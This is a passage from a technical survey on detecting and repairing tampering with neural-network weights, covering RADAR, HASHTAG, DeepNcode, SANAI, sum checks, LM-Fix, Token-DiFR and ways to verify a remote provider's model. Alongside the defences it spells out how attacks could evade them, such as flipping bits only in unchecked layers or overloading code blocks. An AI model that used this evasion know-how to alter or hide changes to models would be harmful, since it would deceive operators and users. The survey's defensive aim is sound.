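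The attacker could also avoid top bits and flip second-highest bits instead. Each such flip changes M by only 64, which changes the second check bit about half the time. On ResNet-20, about 30 of these flips did as much damage as ten top-bit flips. If the 30 flips fell in different groups, all of them would go undetected only about once in a billion attempts. A third check bit, floor(M/64) mod 2, catches any such flip that is alone in its group.

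### Weight encoding and HASHTAG

Liu, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Concurrent Weight Encoding-based Detection for Bit-Flip Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, tried to detect flips quickly without disturbing normal inference. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, the method selects sensitive weights by their gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight affects the network's error, and trains a simple classifier to recognise flips among them.

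According to the same account, weight encoding detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 and all attacks on ResNet-34 and MobileNet, using 26 to 302 KB of extra storage. But its trained classifier also raised false alarms, which would lead to needless reloads, for 12% of intact ResNet-20 models, 4% of ResNet-34 models and 6% of MobileNet models.

HASHTAG avoids false alarms by computing an exact check value, an 8-bit Pearson hash, for each layer it covers. The software keeps a running value between 0 and 255. For each weight, it XORs the running value with the weight's eight bits, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. It then looks up the result in a table that contains every number from 0 to 255 once, in random order, and the entry becomes the new running value. The final value is the layer's hash.

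If one weight changes, the running value changes at that point and stays different until the end, because the table never gives the same output for two different inputs. HASHTAG therefore detects any change to a single weight in a covered layer, whichever bit flipped. If several weights change, the last changed weight can restore the correct running value, but only one of that weight's 256 possible values does so. Such an attack therefore goes undetected about once in 256 attempts, or 0.4% of the time. An attack that changes several weights in each of two covered layers goes undetected about once in 65,536 attempts.

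HASHTAG covers only the layers with the highest sensitivity scores. It scores each weight p by (p × gradient)², which estimates how much the network's error would change if the weight's sign were reversed, then averages the five highest scores in each layer. Reversing the sign only roughly approximates a real bit flip. For example, reversing the sign of 5 gives −5, but flipping its top bit gives −123. The score therefore understates the damage from flipping small weights, which attacks tend to target. Even so, the two highest-scoring layers of ResNet-20 were also the two that progressive bit search attacked most.

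Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran that search 50 times on each of six image classifiers. HASHTAG detected every attack after hashing one layer of AlexNet or VGG11, two of ResNet-20 or ResNet-18, three of ResNet-34 or five of MobileNetV2. Even with no misses in 50 attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. The hashes and tables took up at most 1.3 KB. On a small Nvidia board, hashing took less than 1% of the time needed to run the network on the board's GPU.

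The paper criticises RADAR because its sums miss certain even numbers of flips, especially in large groups. This is correct, since a pair of top-bit flips in one group has a 50% chance of escaping RADAR and only a 0.4% chance of escaping HASHTAG. The paper also reports a detection rate of 96.2% for RADAR on ResNet-18 and 100% for HASHTAG, but these figures are harder to compare because RADAR checks every layer, while HASHTAG hashed seven layers for the comparison. RADAR also narrows each detected flip to a group of 512 weights, whereas a HASHTAG mismatch shows only that something in the layer has changed.

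A bigger problem is that HASHTAG leaves most layers unchecked. Its threat model allows the attacker to know which layers it checks, so an attacker could flip bits only in the others without changing any hash. The experiments did not include this attack, because their search chose bits without regard to the check. Random faults in the unchecked layers would also go undetected.

### DeepNcode and other codes inside the weights

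*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness in RADAR. An attacker who can flip one of the stored check bits needs only one extra flip to hide a change, so RADAR depends on protected on-chip memory. DeepNcode needs no separate check values because it stores each weight as a longer code word.

In ordinary 4-bit form, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so flipping the first bit turns 5 into −3. DeepNcode's shortest code stores 5 as 0101110 and −3 as 1010001, which differ in all seven bits. Only 16 of the 128 possible seven-bit patterns are valid. Any two valid patterns differ in at least three bits, so the decoder can detect any one or two flipped bits in a weight.

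Velčický and colleagues ran about 7,500 attacks on unprotected image classifiers. Some ruined accuracy, some made the classifier label images from one or more categories as another, and some made it misclassify a single picture. They recorded which weights changed and calculated how many bit flips the same changes would need in coded form. On average, the number of flips rose 6.6 to 7.6 times for 4-bit networks and 11.3 to 12.4 times for 8-bit ones.

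These multiples apply if the attacker still wants the same changes. An attacker who knew the code could look for changes that need fewer flips. For example, −8 has the code word 1111111, which is three flips from the code word for 5, and changing 5 to −8 alters the weight by 13 steps instead of 8. Against such an attacker, the shortest code might triple the number of flips rather than multiply it by seven. The code also contains no secret, so software that can write to the weights can write valid code words.

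The codes increase weight memory by 75% to 125% for 4-bit weights and by 50% to 75% for 8-bit weights. Decoding the 4-bit ResNet-20 before every run would add about 37% to the running time. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding only once every 1,000 runs, because Rowhammer would need at least 11 seconds to make enough flips. This brings back the detection delay that run-time checking is supposed to remove. The network also has to run from decoded weights between decodings, and a single flip can change those as easily as before if they are in DRAM. Velčický and colleagues argue that frequent decoding would detect every attack, but they do not test this.

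Check bits can be stored without extra memory. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) does this by using the fact that neural networks have few large weights. In an 8-bit weight between −64 and 63, the top two bits are always equal. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −12 is 11110100. One of the two bits can therefore hold a check bit, and the hardware can restore the original bit by copying the other.

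Guan and colleagues retrained each network so that only the eighth weight in each block of eight could be large, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. The seven small weights each have a spare bit, and together these bits hold a code that can correct one flipped bit in the block and detect two. They designed the code for random faults, not for an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, by Hosseini, Liu and colleagues, addresses deliberate flips with built-in marks that protect the top bits.

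### SANAI's keyed check bits

In November 2026, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, combined hidden check bits with a secret key. The scheme prepares a model as follows:

1. It ranks the layers by how much damage errors in them do, and protects the most sensitive ones up to a chosen share of the model.
2. It takes the top bits of the weights in those layers. In the version for language models, the top four bits of 12 weights form a block of 48 bits.
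3. It computes 88 check bits for each block with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that can handle many flips. This one can correct any 12.
4. It hides the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers.

The secret key determines how the scheme disguises the check bits. In the scheme's attack analysis, the key also determines which weights share a block. The simplest disguise pairs each check bit with a secret bit and flips the check bit if the secret bit is 1. A check bit of 1 then becomes 0, and storing it in the lowest bit of a weight of 5 (00000101) changes the weight to 4 (00000100). To check the model, the software uses the key to recover the check bits and tests whether they match the top bits. It can then use the check bits for repair.

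The file stays the same size, but the carrier weights lose precision. In its main tests, SANAI stores five check bits in each carrier weight, which leaves three of the eight bits for the weight's own value. That value can therefore move by up to about 16 steps. The paper's statement that a carrier moves by at most one step can be true only if the carrier holds one check bit. The researchers nevertheless report no measurable loss of accuracy on small image classifiers. Anyone who adopts the scheme should measure its effect on their own model and compute hashes and digital signatures after adding the check bits. Four-bit models have too few spare bits for the scheme.

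SANAI's tests covered image classifiers and ten language models with 82 million to 13 billion weights. To test detection, Rahaman and colleagues flipped between 1 and 100 random sign bits in the protected layers of Qwen2-0.5B. The check reported tampering in all 140 trials and raised no false alarms in 11.9 million blocks of the intact model.

SANAI detected SilentStriker, an attack that keeps a model's text fluent while making its answers worse, on all four models tested. In one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 160 bit flips lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 70% to 37%.

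These results depend on protecting the right layers. In another attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all ten flips fell in one layer. SANAI left that layer unprotected when it covered 10% or 20% of the weights, so the code could not detect the flips and the model's score stayed at 27%. At 30%, the protected set included the layer. On Qwen2-0.5B, ranking layers by the size of their weights left all ten attacked bits unprotected even at 40% coverage, while a ranking based on gradients included them.

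Rahaman and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the error-correcting code and tried to put 13 flips in one block, one more than the code can correct. When neighbouring weights shared a block and the attacker knew the layout, about 600 flips did as much damage to Qwen2-0.5B as 26 did without protection. When a secret key determined which weights shared a block, no block received more than three flips, even in attacks with 1,300 flips. An attacker who had the key could overload blocks again. The check still detected tampering in those tests but could no longer repair the weights.

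Decoding hundreds of millions of blocks in software on every pass of a large model would probably be too slow, so Rahaman and colleagues designed a separate hardware checker that examines weights as the chip fetches them. It treats 16 consecutive weights as one block and stores 14 disguised check bits in their lowest bits. It detected all 70,192 single flips in tests that spread them evenly over the eight bit positions, and it raised no false alarms while the network classified 100 pictures.

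The checker would add 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its power for active computation, without slowing it down. These figures come from a chip design for an image classifier with about 140,000 weights, so they do not show how much area or power a checker for a large language model would add. A second design detected no sign-bit flips, because each flip shifted its check sum by exactly two steps and left the result unchanged.

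The hardware checker's blocks have fixed positions, and some sets of five or more flips turn one valid block into another. The secret bits hide the check bits but do not change which sets do this, so the checker can miss a carefully chosen set of flips even if the key stays secret. A cryptographic keyed code would not have this weakness, but it would need more room and computation.

### Sum checks on matrix products

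A sum check on a layer's results can detect altered weights and also wrong multiplications, which a check on the weights alone can't detect. Huang and Abraham introduced such sum checks in 1984 under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance.

Each column of a weight matrix contains the weights that multiply one input. Before deployment, the operator adds up each column of the trusted weights and stores the sums. While the network runs, the sum of a layer's outputs should equal the sum of each input multiplied by its column sum:

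y₁ + y₂ + … = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Here, y₁ is the first output, x₁ is the first input, and c₁ is the sum of the first column.

The small layer used earlier to illustrate a bit flip has the weights 0.20, −0.05 and −0.60 for output 1, and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 for output 2. Its column sums are 0.50, 0.35 and −0.50. If a flip changes −0.05 to 1.23, the check gives these results:

| Input | Total expected from the column sums | Total of the actual outputs | Difference |
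|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 1.20 | 3.76 | 2.56 |
| (1, 1, 3) | −0.65 | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The check detects the flip on input (1, 1, 3), even though the layer's final outputs are correct, because it uses the sums from before ReLU is applied. It misses the flip on input (1, 0, 0), but this is harmless because the altered weight doesn't affect the output for that input.

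If a multiplier error changes the second output for (1, 2, 0) from 1.10 to 1.60, the totals differ by 0.50. As with a wrong answer, a repeat run and a readback can then show whether the cause is a transient fault, an altered weight or a faulty circuit.

The check needs little extra arithmetic. Multiplying one input by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes nearly 17 million multiplications, and the check adds 4,096, or about 0.02%, plus the additions needed to sum the outputs. Some programs compute the column sums from the working copy while the network runs. That method detects arithmetic errors but not altered weights, because altered weights affect both sides of the comparison.

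Errors can also cancel. If one weight in a column rises by 1.28 and another falls by 1.28, the column sum stays the same. To make this unlikely, the operator can multiply each output by a secret random number before adding the outputs, and multiply that output's weights by the same number before computing the column sums. RADAR's secret signs work the same way, but with only 1 and −1 as multipliers. If the operator chooses whole numbers at random from 1 to 65,536, two equal and opposite changes in a column cancel only if their multipliers are the same, a 1 in 65,536 chance.

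With integers, the two totals should match exactly as long as the sums do not overflow. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so the check has to allow a small difference. This allowance must be large enough to avoid false alarms but small enough not to hide small edits. The software must also handle "not a number" values explicitly. Testing whether such a value is greater than the allowance always returns false, so a check that rejects only differences above the allowance would accept it.

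Sum checks do not cover embedding table lookups, which involve no matrix product, so the operator has to check those entries another way.

### How the methods compare

The figures for weight encoding in this table come from Javaheripi and Koushanfar.

| Method | What it checks | Detection | False alarms | Cost | Attacker who knows the scheme | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | All weights, mainly their top bits | About 9.6 of 10 chosen flips on ResNet-18 | None expected | 5.6 KB and 0.58–1.83% more time for ResNet-18, simulated | Tested without the key or spacing | Image classifiers |
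| Weight encoding | Selected weights | 96–100% of attacks | 4–12% of intact models | 26–302 KB | No result in the comparison | Image classifiers |
| HASHTAG | The most sensitive layers | All 50 attacks on each of six networks | None | Up to 1.3 KB and under 1% of GPU running time | Assumed but not tested | Image classifiers |
| DeepNcode | All weights | Argued, not tested | None expected | 50–125% more memory, and about 37% more time if decoded before every run | Not tested | Image classifiers |
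| SANAI, software | Top bits in selected layers | All 140 trials with random sign-bit flips | None in 11.9 million blocks | No extra memory, but less precise carrier weights | Tested with and without the key | Language models and image classifiers |
| SANAI, hardware | Nearly all bits of all weights | All 70,192 single flips | None on 100 pictures | 0.41% more chip area | Not tested with chosen sets of flips | One small image classifier |
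| Sum check on products | Weights in use, and arithmetic | Any single error larger than the rounding allowance | Possible if the allowance is too small | About 0.02% more multiplications for a large matrix | Needs secret multipliers | Suitable for any network with matrix products |

The SANAI tests are the most relevant to an operator of language models because they included both language models and an attacker who had the key. The high detection rates for RADAR and HASHTAG come mainly from attacks that were not designed to avoid the check. These rates are good evidence that the two methods detect the attacks of 2019 to 2021, but weaker evidence that they would detect an attacker who has read the papers.

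Operators can't add SANAI's hardware checker to a GPU they have already bought. A sum check with secret multipliers is easier to add to existing machines, and a full readback every minute can find changes that the sum check misses.

Whether a check works also depends on how the network runs. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that defences made for deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch are inadequate when a compiler turns the model into a standalone program. An operator should therefore test the check on the version that will run, by changing a few known bits in a spare replica and confirming that the alarm goes off. Even a weak check catches single top-bit flips, so the test should also include pairs of flips and flips of lower bits.

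## Test inputs with known outputs

Customers who use a model over the internet can't read its weights, but they can send it a test input whose correct output they recorded in advance and check whether the model returns the same output. Operators also use test inputs, because running one tests the arithmetic circuits and the software as well as the weights. But a test input reveals a changed weight only if the change affects the output for that input, so detection depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses.

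### Choosing inputs that respond to changes

Suppose an image classifier gives one photo a 99% probability of showing a cat and another 51%, with dog as the only alternative. If a change to the weights lowers both probabilities by two percentage points, the classifier still labels the first photo a cat but now labels the second a dog. *TamperNN* (2019) uses inputs like the second photo, for which the classifier is almost undecided between categories. These inputs lie near a decision boundary and are useful when a service returns only the category.

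If a change alters the answer to a randomly chosen test input with probability p, at least one of s such inputs will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers change for several kinds of test image in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. They altered image classifiers in six ways, including bit flips, backdoors and quantization, and made 30 altered versions for each of nine combinations of network and dataset. The last column below applies the formula to their averages.

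| Test images | Average share that changed category | Images needed for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 63 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 34 |
| Images optimised against a set of altered models | 20.8% | 20 |
| Images near a boundary, made with a generative model | 29.4% | 14 |
| Images near a steep boundary | 49.4% | 7 |

These image counts are too low because p varies from one alteration to another. If half the altered models changed 14.2% of their answers and the other half changed none, the average would still be 7.1%, but no number of ordinary images would expose the second half.

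The sensitive samples in the table come from He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, who look for inputs whose outputs respond most strongly to the weights. For a network with weights W and outputs f₁, f₂ and so on, they define the sensitivity of an input x as

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖².

The derivative ∂fᵢ/∂W measures how much output i changes for a small change in each weight. S is the sum of the squares of these derivatives over all weights and outputs. The method starts from an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise S, while keeping the image close to the original.

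The small layer from the earlier bit-flip example has three inputs, two outputs and six weights. If an output is positive, its rate of change with respect to each of its weights is the input that weight multiplies. If ReLU has set the output to zero, the rate is zero.

| Input | Positive outputs | S | Weights whose small changes affect the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Both | 2 | 2 of 6 |
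| (1, 1, 3) | Output 2 | 11 | 3 of 6 |
| (4, 4, 0) | Both | 64 | 4 of 6 |
| (4, 1, 1) | Both | 36 | All 6 |

The input (4, 4, 0) has the highest score, but its third value is zero, so it can't reveal a change to either weight that multiplies that value. Inside a large network, a neuron (one of the numbers that a layer passes on) hides changes to the weights that multiply it whenever it is zero. He et al. therefore generate many sensitive images and build a small set from them one image at a time, always adding the image that activates the most neurons not yet active for any image in the set.

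S also describes only small changes. For the input (4, 1, 2), output 1 is zero and its weights contribute nothing to S, yet the bit flip in the earlier example was large enough to make that output positive.

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee) tests the method on networks that recognise faces, traffic signs and everyday objects. The table shows how often the test images failed to reveal a change when the service returned only the most likely category.

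| Change to the network | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression to save storage | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

For the first three changes, testing with two sensitive images brought the miss rate below 1%, while testing with ordinary images required between 21 and 83. More detailed outputs also reduced misses. With a single image, the miss rate for the backdoor fell from 5.93% to 0.43% when the service also returned the top category's probability to two decimal places, and to zero when it returned the top three categories.

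These rates are far better than the 13% that Hoque et al. measured for the same kind of image. He et al. repeated each test 10,000 times with different choices of images, but apparently on the same few altered networks. They also optimised the images for the weights of the last layer, reasoning that all known attacks had to change it. Bit flips can occur in any layer, so 13% is a better guide for a customer who doesn't know what may have changed.

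### LM-Fix: one token and an exact comparison

LM-Fix, the system that Tahmasivand and colleagues built for language models, doesn't need specially optimised inputs. It works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, the intact model processes a fixed prompt and generates one token (a word or piece of a word). LM-Fix stores reference data for the final layer's output, which consists of the scores from which the model would choose that token.
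2. After the deployed model has answered a user, but before the user receives the answer, it processes the same prompt again.
3. LM-Fix compares the new scores with the reference. Any difference, however small, counts as a fault and starts a repair.

Comparing scores is much stricter than comparing tokens, because a change can shift every score without changing which one is highest. The reference takes up less than 1 KB, which is enough for a hash of the scores but not for the complete set. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the complete set would take 256 KB at two bytes per score.

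Tahmasivand and colleagues tested LM-Fix by flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights. With a 200-token prompt, LM-Fix detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. The paper's text puts detection at over 98% for this prompt length, but in its table only one of the ten models reached that.

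The length of the prompt makes a large difference. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in bfloat16, the results were:

| Tokens in the test prompt | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 83.7% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 600 | 97.0% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% |

The first few tokens of a test prompt improve detection the most and add almost no time, because the GPU has to fetch the weights once however short the prompt is. Flipping a low bit in a weight changes a layer's sum so little that rounding often removes the difference, and each extra token is another chance for a difference to remain after rounding. Lengthening the prompt from 200 to 1,000 tokens detects another 4.5% of flips but quadruples the added time.

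The relative increase in time is for answers of up to 200 tokens with a test after each one. It would be smaller with longer answers or less frequent tests.

Several flips are easier to detect than one. If the 200-token test misses 6.4% of single flips in this model, it should miss two independent flips about 0.4% of the time, and the paper reports nearly 100% detection for multiple flips. LM-Fix also detected every attack the team reproduced from two earlier papers. These attacks used 5 to 25 chosen flips in a model with 3 billion weights.

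### Whether the missed flips are harmless

Tahmasivand and colleagues call the flips that LM-Fix misses "silent safe bit-flips" because these flips made no meaningful difference to perplexity and most were in the lowest bits of the weights, where a flip changes the value very little.

This is convincing for random single bit flips, because if rounding removes a change's effect over 200 tokens, it will usually do so in a user's conversation too.

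Perplexity can't support a broader claim, because it averages over a whole text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ)),

where N is the number of tokens and P(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a change makes one token in 10,000 a thousand times less likely and affects nothing else. The average in the exponent rises by log(1,000)/10,000, or about 0.0007, so a perplexity of 8.43 becomes about 8.436. Nobody would notice the difference, even if that one token were the dose in a medical answer.

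Small weight changes can also combine to do harm, as did the edits that made Liu and Tsai's model give "hot" as the opposite of "hot". The trials with random single flips provide no evidence about deliberate edits of this kind.

Even a harmless flip can be a warning, so an operator who uses LM-Fix should still watch the hardware's error counts.

### Why the same weights can give different numbers

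An exact comparison is useful only if intact weights always produce the same output, but rounding makes floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. FP16 can't represent 2,049, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s first gives 2,050.

A GPU splits each long sum into parts that it adds in parallel, and its software chooses the split for speed. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that most GPU routines give the same result every time for the same input, but not when the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together) changes. On a busy server, this number changes from moment to moment.

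Most of the resulting differences are too small to change a token. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only positions before the two answers had diverged. But one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most probable token.

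The same calculation can also give different results on different types of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100. With the standard routines, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three GPUs, even in 32-bit arithmetic, so a test that required an exact match across them would have reported a fault for all seven. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, but only by a few millionths of the output's scale or less.

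ReproFuse fixes the order of additions in every sum based only on the matrix sizes, and it avoids the specialised circuits whose rounding varies between GPU generations. With it, all seven multiplications matched to the last bit on the three GPUs, and batch size did not affect the results for batches of up to 64. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for the same purpose. It covers only the matrix multiplications in the linear layers, so other steps, such as attention, could still differ between GPUs.

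For an operator who tests a single machine, it is easier to run the test prompt alone at a fixed batch size and record a separate reference for each type of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) likewise restricts exact checks to one GPU architecture. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a fixed batch is not enough, because scheduling, precision settings and software versions can also change the arithmetic. The operator therefore has to record these settings with the reference and renew the reference after an update. LM-Fix can also run its test in the same batch as users' requests, but an exact comparison would then need routines whose results don't depend on the batch.

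The software that prepares prompts for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the same test can produce a different input after midnight. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two days, the date change alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs. Sending a fixed list of tokens instead of text avoids the problem.

The key-value cache can cause the opposite error, a missed fault. If the server has kept the intermediate results from its last run of the test prompt, it may reuse them and process only the final token with the current weights. A 200-token test could then detect little more than a one-token test. For Llama 3.1, the detection rate could fall from 93.6% towards 18.9%. The operator should turn off this reuse for the test.

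### Setting a tolerance

If the arithmetic isn't repeatable, the tester has to allow small differences in the outputs, which creates the same trade-off between false alarms and missed tampering as in a sum check.

Suppose that rounding noise in a test score follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an altered weight raises the average to 3. A server that runs one test a minute would get these results:

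| Alarm if the score exceeds | False alarms | Chance that one test misses the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 a day | 16% |
| 3 | 2 a day | 50% |
| 4 | 1 every 22 days | 84% |

Averaging several scores gives a better trade-off. The noise in an average of four independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. With the limit at 2, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1 in 30,000 and the chance of a miss to 2.3%. Operators can also use a tight tolerance if an alarm only triggers a readback, which shows whether the weights have changed.

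Karvonen and colleagues apply this approach to language models with Token-DiFR, which compares a model's answer with the scores that a trusted copy gives to each token. Suppose the trusted copy gives "Paris" a score of 8.1, "Lyon" 8.0 and "Tokyo" 3.0. If the tested model answers "Lyon", the score is 0.1 below the top score, which rounding could explain, but "Tokyo" is 5.1 below, which is too much for rounding to explain. When the model picks tokens partly at random, both copies have to use the same random numbers, which the method adds to the scores before comparing.

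The tester first runs the method on machines known to be intact and sets the limit just outside the range of their average gaps. When runs used the same random numbers, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR could distinguish a model quantized to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

The limit depends on which machines count as intact. In tests of one Qwen model, including both A100 and H200 GPUs widened the normal range and made a small change in sampling randomness hard to detect. The change was much easier to detect when both copies ran on the same type of GPU. Quantization to four bits changes nearly every weight, so the noise it adds could easily hide a single flipped bit with a mild effect.

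### Changes that affect only rare inputs

Testers don't know the trigger for a backdoor, so a test that compares only the model's answers will probably miss the backdoor. A test that compares raw scores is more likely to detect it, because the altered weights usually shift the scores slightly even for ordinary inputs.

Some weights have no effect on most inputs, like those in the embedding tables of a recommendation model. A language model also has an embedding table, which converts each token of the prompt into numbers. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, this table has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 6.5% of all the weights. A test prompt of 1,000 tokens uses at most 1,000 of the rows. If Tahmasivand and colleagues had spread their flips evenly over all the weights, LM-Fix could have detected no more than about 93.5% of them with a prompt of that length, but it detected 98.1%.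 The trials must therefore have included few or no flips in this table.

In such a model, a test would miss an edit to the row for "hot" unless a prompt contained that word. Reading back the table would catch the edit and adds little work, since the table takes up only about 1 GB. Some models also use this table to compute the scores for the next token, so in those models a change to any row can affect the test.

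Tests of mixture-of-experts models have a similar gap, because these models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A test can't detect a change to an expert it never uses. The tester can record which experts each prompt uses and add prompts until they cover every expert, much as He and colleagues do with neurons.

Longer prompts can detect more changes to the weights, but not every change. A 200-token prompt supplies at most 200 different sets of inputs to a matrix with 4,096 columns, which is too few to determine the weights in even one row. Changes to many weights could therefore cancel out for all 200 sets. Random faults are very unlikely to cancel out this way, but an attacker who knew the prompt might be able to design changes that do, so operators should keep test prompts secret and change them regularly.

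### A check for edits to the last layer

Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, avoid the problem of rare inputs by checking real inputs as they arrive. They studied a face-recognition network that converts each photo into a list of numbers and treats two photos as showing the same person if their lists are similar enough. Weight Surgery, an attack Zehavi and Shamir described in 2023, changes only the last layer of such a network. It can make the network treat two people as one (merging) or stop photos of one person from matching (shattering). It needs no visible trigger, and the network remains accurate for everyone else.

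The defence relies on the earlier layers being intact. For each pair of photos, it measures the similarity at the last layer and again at a layer shortly before it. To interpret these measurements, it needs 64 pairs of photos of the same person and 64 pairs of different people, from which it estimates how common each degree of similarity is in the two groups. At each layer it then computes

score = d/(d + s),

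where d is the estimated density for different people at the measured similarity and s is the density for the same person. If d is 3.0 and s is 0.1 at the earlier layer, the score is 0.97, which means the photos almost certainly show different people. If d is 0.1 and s is 2.4 at the last layer, the score is 0.04, which points to the same person. The gap of 0.93 suggests that someone has merged these two people.

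Khan and colleagues tested 1,000 altered networks for each type of attack. With the limit set to flag one in 1,000 unaffected pairs, the defence found 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of shattered pairs. With the limit set to flag one in 10,000, it still found 92.5% of merged pairs. At a border that makes a million comparisons a day, the first setting would produce about 1,000 false alarms and the second about 100.

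The defence needs no reference from before the attack, which helps if a third party retrained the last layer and nobody has a trusted copy. It also identifies the people affected, which a hash does not. But it works less well for people who look alike, because the earlier layer also separates them less clearly, and it could fail if the attacker changed earlier layers as well. The tests covered one network design. An operator who has a trusted copy of the last layer should compare the weights instead, since that would find any edit to the layer without false alarms.

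### Checking a remote provider's model

Many customers can't run large models themselves, even when the weights are public. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that the smallest recommended setup for one version of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 16 GPUs. These customers therefore rent the model from a hosting company and rely on the company's claim about which model it is running.

Services' claims about which model they run are often inexact. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services that offered Llama models deviated from the published weights. A lower-precision number format or different settings can also change the answers, so these deviations aren't evidence of an attack.

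That audit used model equality testing, which compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a trusted copy. The two models probably differ if answers within each sample resemble one another more than they resemble answers in the other sample. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes, with an average of ten answers per prompt. It is the only check in that survey that a customer can run on a dishonest provider without the provider's help. If the weights are secret, the customer has no trusted copy and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. That comparison can show whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the right model to begin with.

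*One Token Is Enough* uses even shorter answers. When asked for, say, a random number, a language model persistently returns some answers more often than others, so the distribution of its one-token answers can identify it cheaply. This should work well when a provider has swapped one model for another. It seems much less suited to a change like the four flips that altered Qwen3-8B's answer about the first US president, which could easily leave the distribution of its random numbers unchanged. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) also cites a study that found output-only checks unreliable when a provider uses a quantized model or substitutes another model only part of the time.

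Token-DiFR is more precise because it examines every token instead of comparing whole samples. Customers of a service that runs an open-weight model can use it by asking the service to always choose the most probable token, then running the answers through a trusted copy of the model. The copy can process a whole answer at once, which is faster than generating it.

Test inputs with known outputs can also reveal faults outside the weights. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug was in how the software chose tokens, so reading back the weights would not have revealed it.

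Other methods need the provider's cooperation. In TOPLOC, the provider sends a compact record of the model's internal values with each answer, and the customer compares it with those from a trusted copy. Activation-DiFR, a similar method by Karvonen and colleagues, detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. These records show that the model could have processed the text, but not that it would have chosen those words.

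Zero-knowledge proofs give much stronger assurance, since they let a provider prove that it ran the agreed computation without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow for everyday use. For a model with 13 billion weights, one system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

A dishonest provider can also hide a change by recognising test inputs and answering them correctly. Hoque and colleagues show that this is easier when the inputs are more sensitive. Customers who don't trust their provider should therefore include ordinary requests among their tests and send them at irregular times, even though an ordinary request is less likely to reveal a change.

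## Reloading and repairing the weights

When a check raises an alarm, overwriting the altered weights with a correct copy may take only a few seconds, but it doesn't correct the wrong answers the model has already given. Overwriting them too early also destroys the evidence of what happened, so the operator should follow a fixed order of steps.

### Responding to an alarm

The overheads below are for a replica that holds a 16 GB model and answers 20 requests a second, unless the table gives another size.

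| Step | Cost | If the operator skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop serving from the replica | Its share of the service's capacity | 1,200 more suspect answers every minute |
| 2. Save the altered memory | About 1 second, or 1 minute for an 868 GB model | Nobody can tell a hardware fault from an edit |
| 3. Locate the damage | About 0.2 seconds with a hash tree | Every weight needs reloading and every answer needs review |
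| 4. Restore from a verified source | Under a second to several minutes | An unverified source may contain the same error |
| 5. Check the weights again | About 0.2 seconds, plus a few test inputs | A bad source or a defective memory cell goes unnoticed |
| 6. Discard cached results | Up to 0.8 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt again | New answers build on wrong intermediate results |
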